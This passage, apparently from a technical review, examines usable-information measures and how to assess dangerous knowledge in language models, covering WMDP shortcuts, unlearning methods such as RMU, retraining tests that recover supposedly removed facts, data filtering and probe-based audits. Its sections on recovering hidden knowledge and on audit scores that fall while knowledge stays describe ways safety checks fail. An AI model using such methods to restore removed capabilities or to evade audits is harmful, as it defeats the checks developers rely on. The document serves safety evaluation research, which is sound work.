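Pointwise V-information allows a more direct test, because researchers can score the same examples with different observers and correlate the results. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with fine-tuned models. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced fine-tuning with two prompts, one with worked examples and the other with only their labels. The study used seven datasets and eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but ran the largest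 model on only four of the datasets.

| What changed | Observers compared | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model, on SNLI | Four fine-tuned models | Above 0.80 |
| Type of model, on CoLA | Four fine-tuned models | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Random seed, on SNLI | Four runs of BERT | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| One or ten passes through SNLI | Four fine-tuned models | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Choice of worked examples | Three sets per prompted model | Mean 0.55, median 0.71 |
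| Number of worked examples | Two numbers per prompted model | Mean 0.44, median 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.88 means that one run's scores account for about 77% of the variation in another's. On CoLA, one model's scores account for only 16% to 42% of the variation in another's. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to CoLA having less usable information, which makes the scores noisier.

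The prompted scores were much less reliable than one would expect from their medians. The correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of comparisons between different sets of worked examples and in 30% of comparisons between different numbers of examples. Lu and colleagues still call the scores quite stable, partly because they found no significant difference between the average scores from different sets. But the average could be the same for two sets even if different questions came out as hard.

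Adding the same amount to all of one observer's scores doesn't change their correlation with another observer's scores, so two observers could rank all the examples identically and still differ by a full bit on each one.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested how their estimate of the increase in usable information in Etsy listings changed when they varied the prompts, the words used for the two decisions, the model making the decisions and the model predicting them. The estimate was always positive, but its size mostly ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 bits, almost a factor of two. Not all of this variation is due to the observer, since changing the model that makes the decisions changes what the observer has to predict.

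The same test applies to other ways of measuring difficulty in language models. *LLM Complexity* (2026) proposes its own measure and reports that the rankings from most pairs of models correlate moderately to strongly.

Different codes also give partly different results. The two codes Voita and Titov used ranked ELMo's contextual layers differently on two of seven tasks, though by small margins. For named entities, the variational code took 27 kilobits for the first layer and 30 for the second, while the online code took 27 and 26.

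Finzi and colleagues compared two estimates of epiplexity on four groups of datasets. The estimate from the loss curve was typically several times larger than the one from requential coding. The two correlated well, especially within each group, but the researchers warn that this may not hold for other data. The loss-curve estimate takes less compute and is reasonable to use for roughly ranking similar datasets, but not for measuring how many bits a model absorbed.

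### Choices of definition and errors of estimation

These differences have two sources. The linear probe and the network give different scores for Representation A because they are observers from different predictor families, and each score is correct for its family. Two BERT runs with different seeds both try to find the best predictor in the same family, so any difference between their scores is an error.

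Let $\epsilon_0$ be the amount by which the baseline's average loss exceeds the lowest loss the family can achieve without the input. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the same excess for the predictor that sees the input. Apart from chance variation in the test set, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\mathcal V}=I_{\mathcal V}+\epsilon_0-\epsilon_1$$

Neither excess can be negative. The baseline is usually easy to fit, because it only has to learn how common each label is, so $\epsilon_0$ is close to zero. The best predictor that uses the input is harder to find, so imperfect training normally makes usable information look smaller than it is.

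A bad baseline instead raises the estimate. Suppose that for Representation B the baseline assigns probabilities of 75% and 25% to two labels that are equally common. Its loss is then 1.21 bits instead of 1, so the estimate rises from 0.278 to 0.49 bits even though the probe has not improved.

Something similar seems to have happened in the prompted experiments. MultiNLI has three labels that are about equally common, so a good baseline gives each a probability of about one third. No answer can then score more than $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. But Lu and colleagues report an average of 2.57 bits for the largest model's correct answers. The label-only prompt must have given the correct labels far too little probability.

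On CoLA, the same model was right 72% of the time, and its scores averaged 1.16 bits for right answers and −7.68 for wrong ones. The overall average is therefore about −1.3 bits per example, although V-information cannot be negative. The scores may still help to find difficult examples, which was the researchers' main purpose, but they are poor estimates of V-information in bits.

Overfitting inflates the estimate if researchers test the probe on its training examples, and lowers it if they test it on new ones.

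Researchers can check for some of these errors by comparing the baseline's loss with the entropy of the labels, and by training on less data to see whether the estimate changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 80% of SNLI's training data gave the same estimate, on average, as all of it. This suggests that they had enough data, but it does not prove that training found the best predictor. If the small network had gotten stuck while training on Representation A, its estimate would have been 0 bits, the same as the linear probe's.

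We could remove this error by changing the definition. Finzi and colleagues mention restricting the family to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. Whatever the procedure finds is then closer to being correct by definition, but the score applies only to that procedure. Prequential codelength and excess description length already depend on the training procedure. The effect can be large. For example, supervised training needed much bigger updates to match reinforcement learning. Whitney and colleagues point out that even the order of the examples can noticeably change a codelength on small datasets.

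### When naming the observer helps

Xu and colleagues call the explicit assumptions of V-information "a feature instead of a bug". Every estimate of mutual information also relies on a predictor or some other approximation, and V-information at least makes that choice visible.

This is a good reply when the observer is a real system. If a company plans to monitor a model with a linear probe, it needs to know that the probe will extract no information from Representation A. The 1 bit available to a network and the mutual information would both be irrelevant. The reply also works when the observer is the rest of the model, as in the stitching experiments of Almudévar and Ortega, where the observer is the later layers of a particular network rather than a hypothetical reader.

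It is weaker when no particular observer is of interest, because the researcher then usually picks the predictive family, often because it takes little compute or is customary. A researcher who wanted to show that a model did not encode some property could try several families and report only the lowest score, which would still be correct. The people who will rely on the result should therefore name the observer before anyone sees the scores.

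Describing a real person as a predictive family is harder still. The family would have to include every way the person could turn an input into probabilities. The person can learn a new method, ask a friend or consult a language model, and each of these adds predictors. Limits on time and money mostly restrict which predictors the person can find, but V-information assumes that the observer has already found the best one.

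Frey and Ethayarajh state that human learners meet the requirement of optional ignorance, meaning that they can disregard the input. People may be able to do this in principle, but in practice a misleading product description can leave someone worse off than if they had never read it. V-information would count this as zero instead of a loss. The researchers accept this discrepancy because their definition concerns what humans in aggregate could do, not what a typical person does.

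The estimate of usable information for humans came from a survey. Respondents chose what to do with each listing, then estimated how likely another person who saw the listing would be to guess their choice. This is a sensible substitute for listing the predictors, but it depends on how well people judge their own predictability. The survey also compared old and new listings, which is easier than measuring everything a person could learn from either.

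For real people, testing several observers whose resources roughly span theirs is more practical. A study might use a linear probe, a small network and a large fine-tuned model, each with a stated amount of data and computing. If all three give similar scores, the exact description of the person matters less, though someone with more resources than the strongest observer could still extract more information.

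### What to report

A number of bits is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the researchers also state how they obtained it:

| What to state | Details to include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The property, the source and number of examples, and how many were for testing | A probe may be too short of data, or the score may come from its training examples |
| Predictive family | The type and size of predictor, which weights are trainable, and the layer it reads | Readers cannot tell whether 0 bits means "absent" or "not linear" |
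| Training method | The stopping rule and number of seeds, plus the order of the data for codes or the worked examples for prompts | An unlucky run may look like missing information |
| Losses | The loss with and without the input, beside the entropy of the labels | A bad baseline may inflate the score |
| Range | Scores for several observers, chosen in advance | Someone may have picked the observer that gave the preferred answer |

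Researchers should report the range across seeds separately from the range across families. More seeds or better training can narrow the first, but the second can remain wide however careful they are. For Representation A, they should report 0 bits for a linear probe and 1 bit for a small network, rather than an average of 0.5 bits, which is wrong for both.

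## Do bits assess dangerous knowledge better than benchmark accuracy?

In a test of dangerous knowledge, the relevant observer is a person who might misuse the model. Evaluators want to know how much the model would help that person cause serious harm, which they call uplift. If someone with given skills and resources would succeed at a task with probability $p_0$ alone and $p_1$ with the model, the uplift is $p_1-p_0$.

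Suppose that people with basic training succeed 2% of the time alone and 10% of the time with the model, while experts succeed 60% of the time alone and 62% with it. The model's uplift is then 8 percentage points for the first group and 2 for the second. No test of the model by itself, in bits or in percentages, can measure either uplift. Such tests measure only whether the model holds the relevant knowledge and how hard that knowledge would be to extract.

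### A benchmark of stand-in questions

One widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because publishing the most dangerous questions would help attackers, experts wrote about neighbouring knowledge instead, such as the research that comes before a dangerous step. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

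According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check that the public questions were good stand-ins for more sensitive ones, they also tested two models on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

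They also designed WMDP to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Their method, CUT, lowered the biology score of a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, the benchmark of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes of the activations then did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers took this as evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

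Researchers still use the benchmark this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates its unlearning method by how much WMDP accuracy falls and how much MMLU accuracy remains.

However, part of a WMDP score has little to do with dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 50% to 55%. All three chose the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently at random.

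O'Brien and colleagues labelled those 405 as shortcut questions and the other 868 as robust. They then tested three models of their own, two of which they had trained on data with most of the relevant biology filtered out:

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

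Some of the 405 shortcut questions probably do test biology, since a model that knows the subject may recognise the one true statement among four options. The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on these questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. Filtering out biology should hardly have affected the shortcut questions if they rewarded only test-taking tricks. *BenchMarker* (2026) also warns that options-only tests can exaggerate how common shortcuts are. On one other benchmark, a further check reduced the estimated share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

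WMDP also leaves strong models little room to improve. Yi-34B, an open model, already scored 76.3% on the biology questions in the 2024 study.

### Low scores that hide knowledge

Unlearning might remove a fact from the weights or only stop the model from giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using mutual information. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

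$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

This cannot be computed directly, so the researchers test it by retraining the model. They start with independent facts, so that knowing some does not make the rest easier to guess. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth.

This separates recovery from new learning. The retraining data contained neither the remaining facts nor any clue to them, so if the model gets those facts right, they must already have been in the weights. An ordinary relearning test, which measures how much training it takes to restore the score, cannot rule out that the training supplied the answers.

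Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using the dates of historical events, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. One of the methods, RMU, is closely related to CUT and disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. When unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact, the unlearned model could be retrained to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

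This percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 70%. Guessing would give 25%, so the unlearned model would still have recovered about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

To check that the retraining did not leak answers, the researchers made up names and birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the pairs. Its best score on the remaining birth years was 31.2%, slightly above guessing. Luck could explain much of the difference, because this was the best result they could get and the test had a few hundred questions.

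They also checked whether the test could find facts that were definitely there. They taught a model the invented birth years until it reached 98% accuracy, then trained only its later layers to hide them, so the earlier layers still held the facts. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%.

We can convert these scores to bits with Fano's inequality, which relates a reader's error rate to information. If $k$ answers are equally likely and the model is wrong a share $e$ of the time, its answers carry at least

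$$\log_2 k-h(e)-e\log_2(k-1)$$

bits about the right one, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. With four options, the accuracies of 98%, 35% and 83% correspond to at least 1.83, 0.04 and 1.07 bits per fact. The facts never left the weights, so bits calculated from the model's ordinary answers after unlearning would have been as misleading as its accuracy.

The probes of CUT's activations are open to a similar objection. Deeb and Roger note that probes also do poorly on RMU models, even though other methods can still recover the knowledge. The weights can hold facts that don't show up in the activations for a given prompt.

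Later work supports the main finding. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that low accuracy on direct questions does not necessarily mean that unlearning succeeded. In most of the models it tested, questions that required combining several facts recovered more of the knowledge than direct questions did. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that unlearned knowledge can return after further training, even on unrelated material.

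The retraining test also has limits. It might miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because recovering one would not help recover another. It needs independent facts, so it can't assess skills such as programming. The result also depends on the text used for retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that two sets of text restored very different amounts of the same removed knowledge.

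### Models that never learned the material

Developers can instead filter the subject out of the training data, so that the model learns little about it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks.

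Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the lower WMDP scores. Further practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the robust score by about 2 points for both the unfiltered model and a filtered one, so the gap between them stayed almost the same.

The study also tested circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations behind unwanted outputs. Circuit-breaking lowered scores on the robust questions more than filtering did, so anyone choosing a safeguard by benchmark accuracy would have preferred it. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Benchmark accuracy and the amount of training needed to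 recover the knowledge therefore ranked the two safeguards in opposite orders, and the second measure is closer to what a developer releasing the weights needs to know.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. Someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain, because assembling it takes money and expertise.

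Filtering also did not stop the models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. A measurement of the weights, in whatever unit, therefore does not put an upper bound on what the model can do with a search engine.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expressed the effect of filtering training data as a ratio of computation. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss. Filtering out whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient for medicine. Filtering out tokens made it about 7,000 times less efficient for the largest model (1.8 billion parameters), and the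 effect grew with model size.

This ratio already depends on bits, because the loss is a codelength. It can be used to compare models of different sizes even when their benchmark scores are at or near chance. But it describes the original training, not how hard it is to restore medical knowledge afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately with fine-tuning and found token filtering ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

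*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then directly measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that it is costly and error-prone at scale, and seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours.

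### An audit that splits the information in two

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measure unlearning in bits. Their label $Y$ records whether a text was in the data the model was supposed to forget. They compare the activations of the original model, $B$, with those of the unlearned model, $U$, for the same texts.

Some information about $Y$ may be available only from the original model, which they call unlearned knowledge. Information available from both models is residual knowledge. Together these make up everything the original activations carry about the label:

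$$I(Y;B)=\text{unlearned}+\text{residual}$$

The residual part is estimated by training a linear probe on the last layer of each model and pushing the two probes toward the same predictions. The residual knowledge is the entropy of the label minus the probes' average loss. Information that only the original model holds can do little to lower this loss, because the second probe could not match predictions based on it. The estimate is thus a form of usable information and depends on the choice to use linear probes.

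Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). One dataset, TOFU, contains facts about 200 fictitious authors. The other, MUSE, contains news articles and material about Harry Potter. They also report forget quality, a standard score for how closely the unlearned model's outputs match those of a model trained without the data. These are the results for TOFU, with information in bits:

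| Method | Forget quality, Llama | Unlearned, Llama | Residual, Llama | Residual, Gemma | Residual, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

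The last row is a useful check, because probes that simply recognised the texts by their content would have found plenty of information in the retrained model too. The methods ranked similarly on MUSE and on two smaller models.

The individual numbers are less convincing. The total $I(Y;B)$ depends only on the original model, so the unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same value for every method. For Llama, they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. That 0.26-bit difference is more than three times RMU's residual value for Llama. The sums also vary for Gemma, from 0.57 to 0.85, and for Qwen, from 0.70 to 0.93. The ranking of the methods may still be correct despite these errors, but the amounts are not reliable.

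Goel and colleagues then tested whether residual knowledge tracks how easily someone could reconstruct the removed information. They used two recovery methods and compared their audit with membership inference, which judges from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data:

| Model | First recovery method, audit | First recovery method, membership inference | Second recovery method, audit | Second recovery method, membership inference |
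|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The audit did better in all six comparisons. The paper describes these figures as correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in how often reconstruction succeeded. That is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but not enough to certify a model as safe.

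Like other probe estimates, this one is only a lower bound, so a residual near zero does not certify unlearning, although the paper suggests it could.

RMU shows why, because it has the lowest residual knowledge in every column, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of what it had supposedly removed. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, also reached a very different verdict on RMU. They audited 398 public models unlearned on TOFU by eight methods, using questions the models no longer answered. Their audit translates middle- and later-layer activations into likely words and checks whether the top ten include any word tied to the removed author. A score of 0 matches a model trained without those authors, and 1 matches the original model.

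The median score was 0.69 across all models and 0.88 for RMU, close to the original. The two audits examine different layers and different properties, so both could be accurate. RMU may prevent a linear probe of the last layer from detecting a text's membership while leaving the author's name available in earlier layers. An evaluator who used only one audit could draw the wrong conclusion.

Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on a subset of the removed authors and tested them on the rest. To account for new learning, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of the authors. Models with higher audit scores recovered the removed knowledge faster and more fully, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models directly to lower the audit score, the score fell but recovery increased, because the knowledge was still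 there in a form the audit missed. A developer who used residual bits as a training target might well get the same result.

Another reason for caution about both audits is that the models learned about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning. Facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, where a model would normally pick up dangerous knowledge. When Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach invented birth years, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%.

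### The cost of recovery in bits

Evaluators report how much training relearning takes in steps, tokens or examples, which are hard to compare when studies use different batch sizes and question formats. Accuracy is also hard to compare across question formats. By Fano's inequality, a model that recovers 70% accuracy on four-option questions has recovered at least 0.64 bits per fact. If it instead has to name one of 100 equally likely years, 70% accuracy means at least 3.77 bits, almost six times as much.

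A measure in bits could also supply a missing baseline. Deeb and Roger object that in ordinary relearning tests, nobody knows how many steps would show that the knowledge was hidden and how many would show that it was gone. With independent facts, entropy provides a reference point. Let $V$ be the facts kept out of the retraining, $H(V)$ their total entropy, and $L(V)$ the retrained model's codelength for them. The share of the information recovered is

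$$\frac{H(V)-L(V)}{H(V)}$$

If the weights contained nothing about these facts, $L(V)$ would on average be at least $H(V)$, however much the model trained on the others, so the share would be zero or negative.

Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely answers, for a total of 2,000 bits. An engineer trains an unlearned model and a filtered model on 100 of the facts and tests both on the other 900. The unlearned model needs 2 bits for each of the first ten answers, then 0.5 bits for each later one. The filtered model needs 2 bits for every answer it has not yet been trained on.

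| Result | Unlearned model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Codelength of the 100 training answers | 65 bits | 200 bits |
| Codelength of the other 900 answers | 450 bits | 1,800 bits |
| Information recovered about the 900 | 1,350 bits | 0 bits |
| Share recovered | 75% | 0% |

Training on answers worth 65 bits restored 1,350 bits that those answers did not contain. Someone would have to supply all 1,800 bits to the filtered model. These figures would mean the same for a larger model, another subject or questions with ten options.

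Excess description length (EDL) would be the wrong measure here. It subtracts the bits the final model would need for 100 new answers, which is 50 for the unlearned model and 200 for the filtered one. That leaves 15 bits and 0 bits, so the model that needs far more teaching scores lower. Like a model trained on random labels, the filtered model scores zero because learning one independent fact does not help with the next. EDL is better suited to skills, where practice on some questions helps with others, so an evaluator would need separate measures for facts and skills.

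For real facts, general knowledge rules out some answers, so $H(V)$ is lower than the number of options suggests, and nobody knows its exact value. The best available substitute is the codelength of a model trained without the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also argues for judging unlearning against a retrained model instead of by outputs alone. Retraining a large model this way means repeating most of the original training.

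Most of the benefit in this example comes from keeping some facts out of the retraining. Accuracy on those 900 facts would also have shown that the unlearned model still had them. Measuring in bits makes the result easier to compare between models and counts partial knowledge, but it cannot correct the flaws of a badly designed test.

### What a total in bits leaves out

Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 facts are critical to causing harm. If a developer completely removes the other 990 but misses those 10, the model retains 20 of its 2,000 bits, and the audit measures a 99% reduction in information. Removing only the 10 critical facts would make the model much safer, but the audit would measure a reduction of just 1%.

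Experts could weight each fact by its importance, but adding up the weighted bits would still be wrong for a task with several necessary steps, because the value of each fact depends on what the person already knows. If a project needs five steps and a person knows none of them, a model that explains four may still leave them unable to finish. For someone who already knows those four, an explanation of the fifth helps more than an explanation of all the others.

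Bits also differ in how hard they are to obtain. An attacker could look up a thousand bits of textbook biology in an afternoon, while ten bits from an unpublished experiment might take a laboratory months to reproduce. The number of bits needed to recover knowledge therefore doesn't measure the time or money required.

Another difficulty is that the labels rarely capture practical skill. Someone can know which step comes next in a laboratory procedure without being able to carry it out or notice when it has gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP tests factual knowledge and does not directly evaluate dangerous capabilities. Measuring the same multiple-choice answers in bits would have the same limitation.

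The tests are also hard for outsiders to run. The audit by Goel and colleagues requires the model's activations before and after unlearning, and retraining requires permission to change the weights. Both tests also need data about the subject, and for the most dangerous subjects, collecting and labelling that data is itself hazardous. Li and colleagues kept their most sensitive questions private, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they filtered out. Outside researchers therefore have to rely on stand-ins or trust the few people with access.

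### What each measure can show

A human uplift trial measures the quantity evaluators want. Researchers randomly assign people with similar training to work with or without the model, usually on a harmless task that requires similar skills. Both groups can use ordinary resources such as web search. The difference between their success rates estimates the uplift for people like the participants, and includes the effects of practical skill, misunderstanding and bad advice from the model.

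Such trials need many participants. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The results also go out of date when someone finds a better way to use the model, and a harmless substitute task may differ from the dangerous one in ways that matter.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss | What it needs |
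|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Which stand-in questions the model answers now | Hidden knowledge, and whether shortcuts explain the score | Questions and access to the model's answers |
| Relearning cost | Whether removed facts return, and after how much training | Facts hidden separately, and better ways to recover them | Permission to train the model, and independent facts kept out of training |
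| Residual information | How much a chosen reader can still extract from the activations | Knowledge in the weights that the reader cannot find, and which facts will return | Activations from both models, and labelled data |
| Human uplift trial | How much the model helps a particular group with a particular task | Rare successes, other kinds of user and later improvements in method | Many participants, time and a safe task |

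A sensible evaluation would start with the measures that take less effort and use the results to decide where to apply the more demanding ones. High accuracy shows that the model can answer the questions, so there is little reason to look for hidden knowledge of the same facts. The next step is to test whether people can use those facts. If accuracy is low, retraining on independent facts is the most informative next test, since it gave the clearest evidence of knowledge that accuracy and probes had missed. Residual information is most useful for comparing many versions of a model quickly, as long as developers do not train against it.

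How hard it is to recover hidden knowledge matters a great deal when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Hidden knowledge matters less if only the developer can retrain the model, unless a user can bring it out with a prompt.

### Testing which measure predicts recovery

Song and colleagues come closest to testing whether bits predict real recovery better than accuracy does. They measured hundreds of models, retrained some of them and included a model that had never seen the facts. But the facts were about fictitious authors and were taught by fine-tuning, and the audit score is not in bits.

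A better study would add harmless invented facts to the original training data, some independent and others parts of a practical task. Researchers would train one group of models on all the data and another with the facts filtered out, then apply several unlearning methods to the first group. Before any larger attempt at recovery, they would record each model's accuracy, its residual information for several readers, and the share of facts recovered after a small, fixed amount of retraining.

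A separate team that had not seen those scores would then try to recover the knowledge with fixed budgets of time, money and data. The researchers would record how much knowledge the team recovered and how much of each budget it used. They would also choose a few critical facts in advance and score those separately. Finally, volunteers would attempt the practical task with the recovered models, the filtered models or no model.

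The measures in bits would have to predict the team's costs for unlearning methods that weren't used to choose or tune the measures. They should also be compared with accuracy after the same small amount of retraining, because beating accuracy before retraining would be too easy. If bits predicted the costs better, evaluators would have a reason to measure them. If bits predicted the total recovered but not the recovery of critical facts or the volunteers' success, they would be useful for comparing unlearning methods but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.
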